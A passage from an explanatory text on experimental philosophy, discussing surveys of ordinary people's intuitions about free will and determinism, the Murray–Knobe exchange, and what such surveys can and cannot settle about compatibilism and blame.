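| People could still choose otherwise with the same past and laws | 57% | 71% |

These figures are alarming, even allowing for some badly worded questions. Nadelhoffer and colleagues conclude that surveys can't show whether ordinary people are compatibilists until researchers control for such mistakes. They also failed to reproduce Nichols and Knobe's main result when they used slightly different questions.

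In a reply to Knobe's 2025 article, Murray described a study in which a fair number of people agreed with three statements about the same person: that it made no sense to say he made his own choice, that he would act as he did no matter what, and that there was at least a slight chance he could have chosen otherwise. Murray thinks people may have no concept of determinism unless they have studied philosophy, much as most people have no everyday concept of nuclear fission. Knobe thinks people have conflicting intuitions, as philosophers do, but unlike philosophers don't spend decades trying to resolve them. Murray accepts that inconsistent answers don't settle this, because people can be inconsistent about a concept they do have.

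### What a survey can settle

Surveys have cast doubt on Kane's claim that most people are incompatibilists before they study philosophy, but they haven't shown that most people are compatibilists. Nahmias and colleagues claimed only that their results didn't support incompatibilism, and that incompatibilists therefore need to argue for their view, because it requires more to be true of the world than compatibilism does.

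Incompatibilists have an argument for their view, the consequence argument. Nahmias and colleagues answer that if people need an argument to become incompatibilists, then philosophers are talking them into incompatibilism. This is a fair reply to Kane, who claims that philosophers talk people out of it, but it has no bearing on whether the consequence argument is sound. People also make predictable mistakes about probability, so we don't settle what is probable by polling them.

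Ordinary judgements still matter, more than they would for a technical term like "validity" in logic, because the debate is largely about who deserves blame, and people were blaming and excusing one another long before there were theories of free will. A theory on which almost everyone had always blamed the wrong people would need very strong support. The surveys also help to show what people think excuses someone. Most readers excused Jill when scientists changed her vote, but few did when the scientists only predicted it. So if Ana's colleagues found out about her friend's note, they would probably be just as angry about the broken promise.
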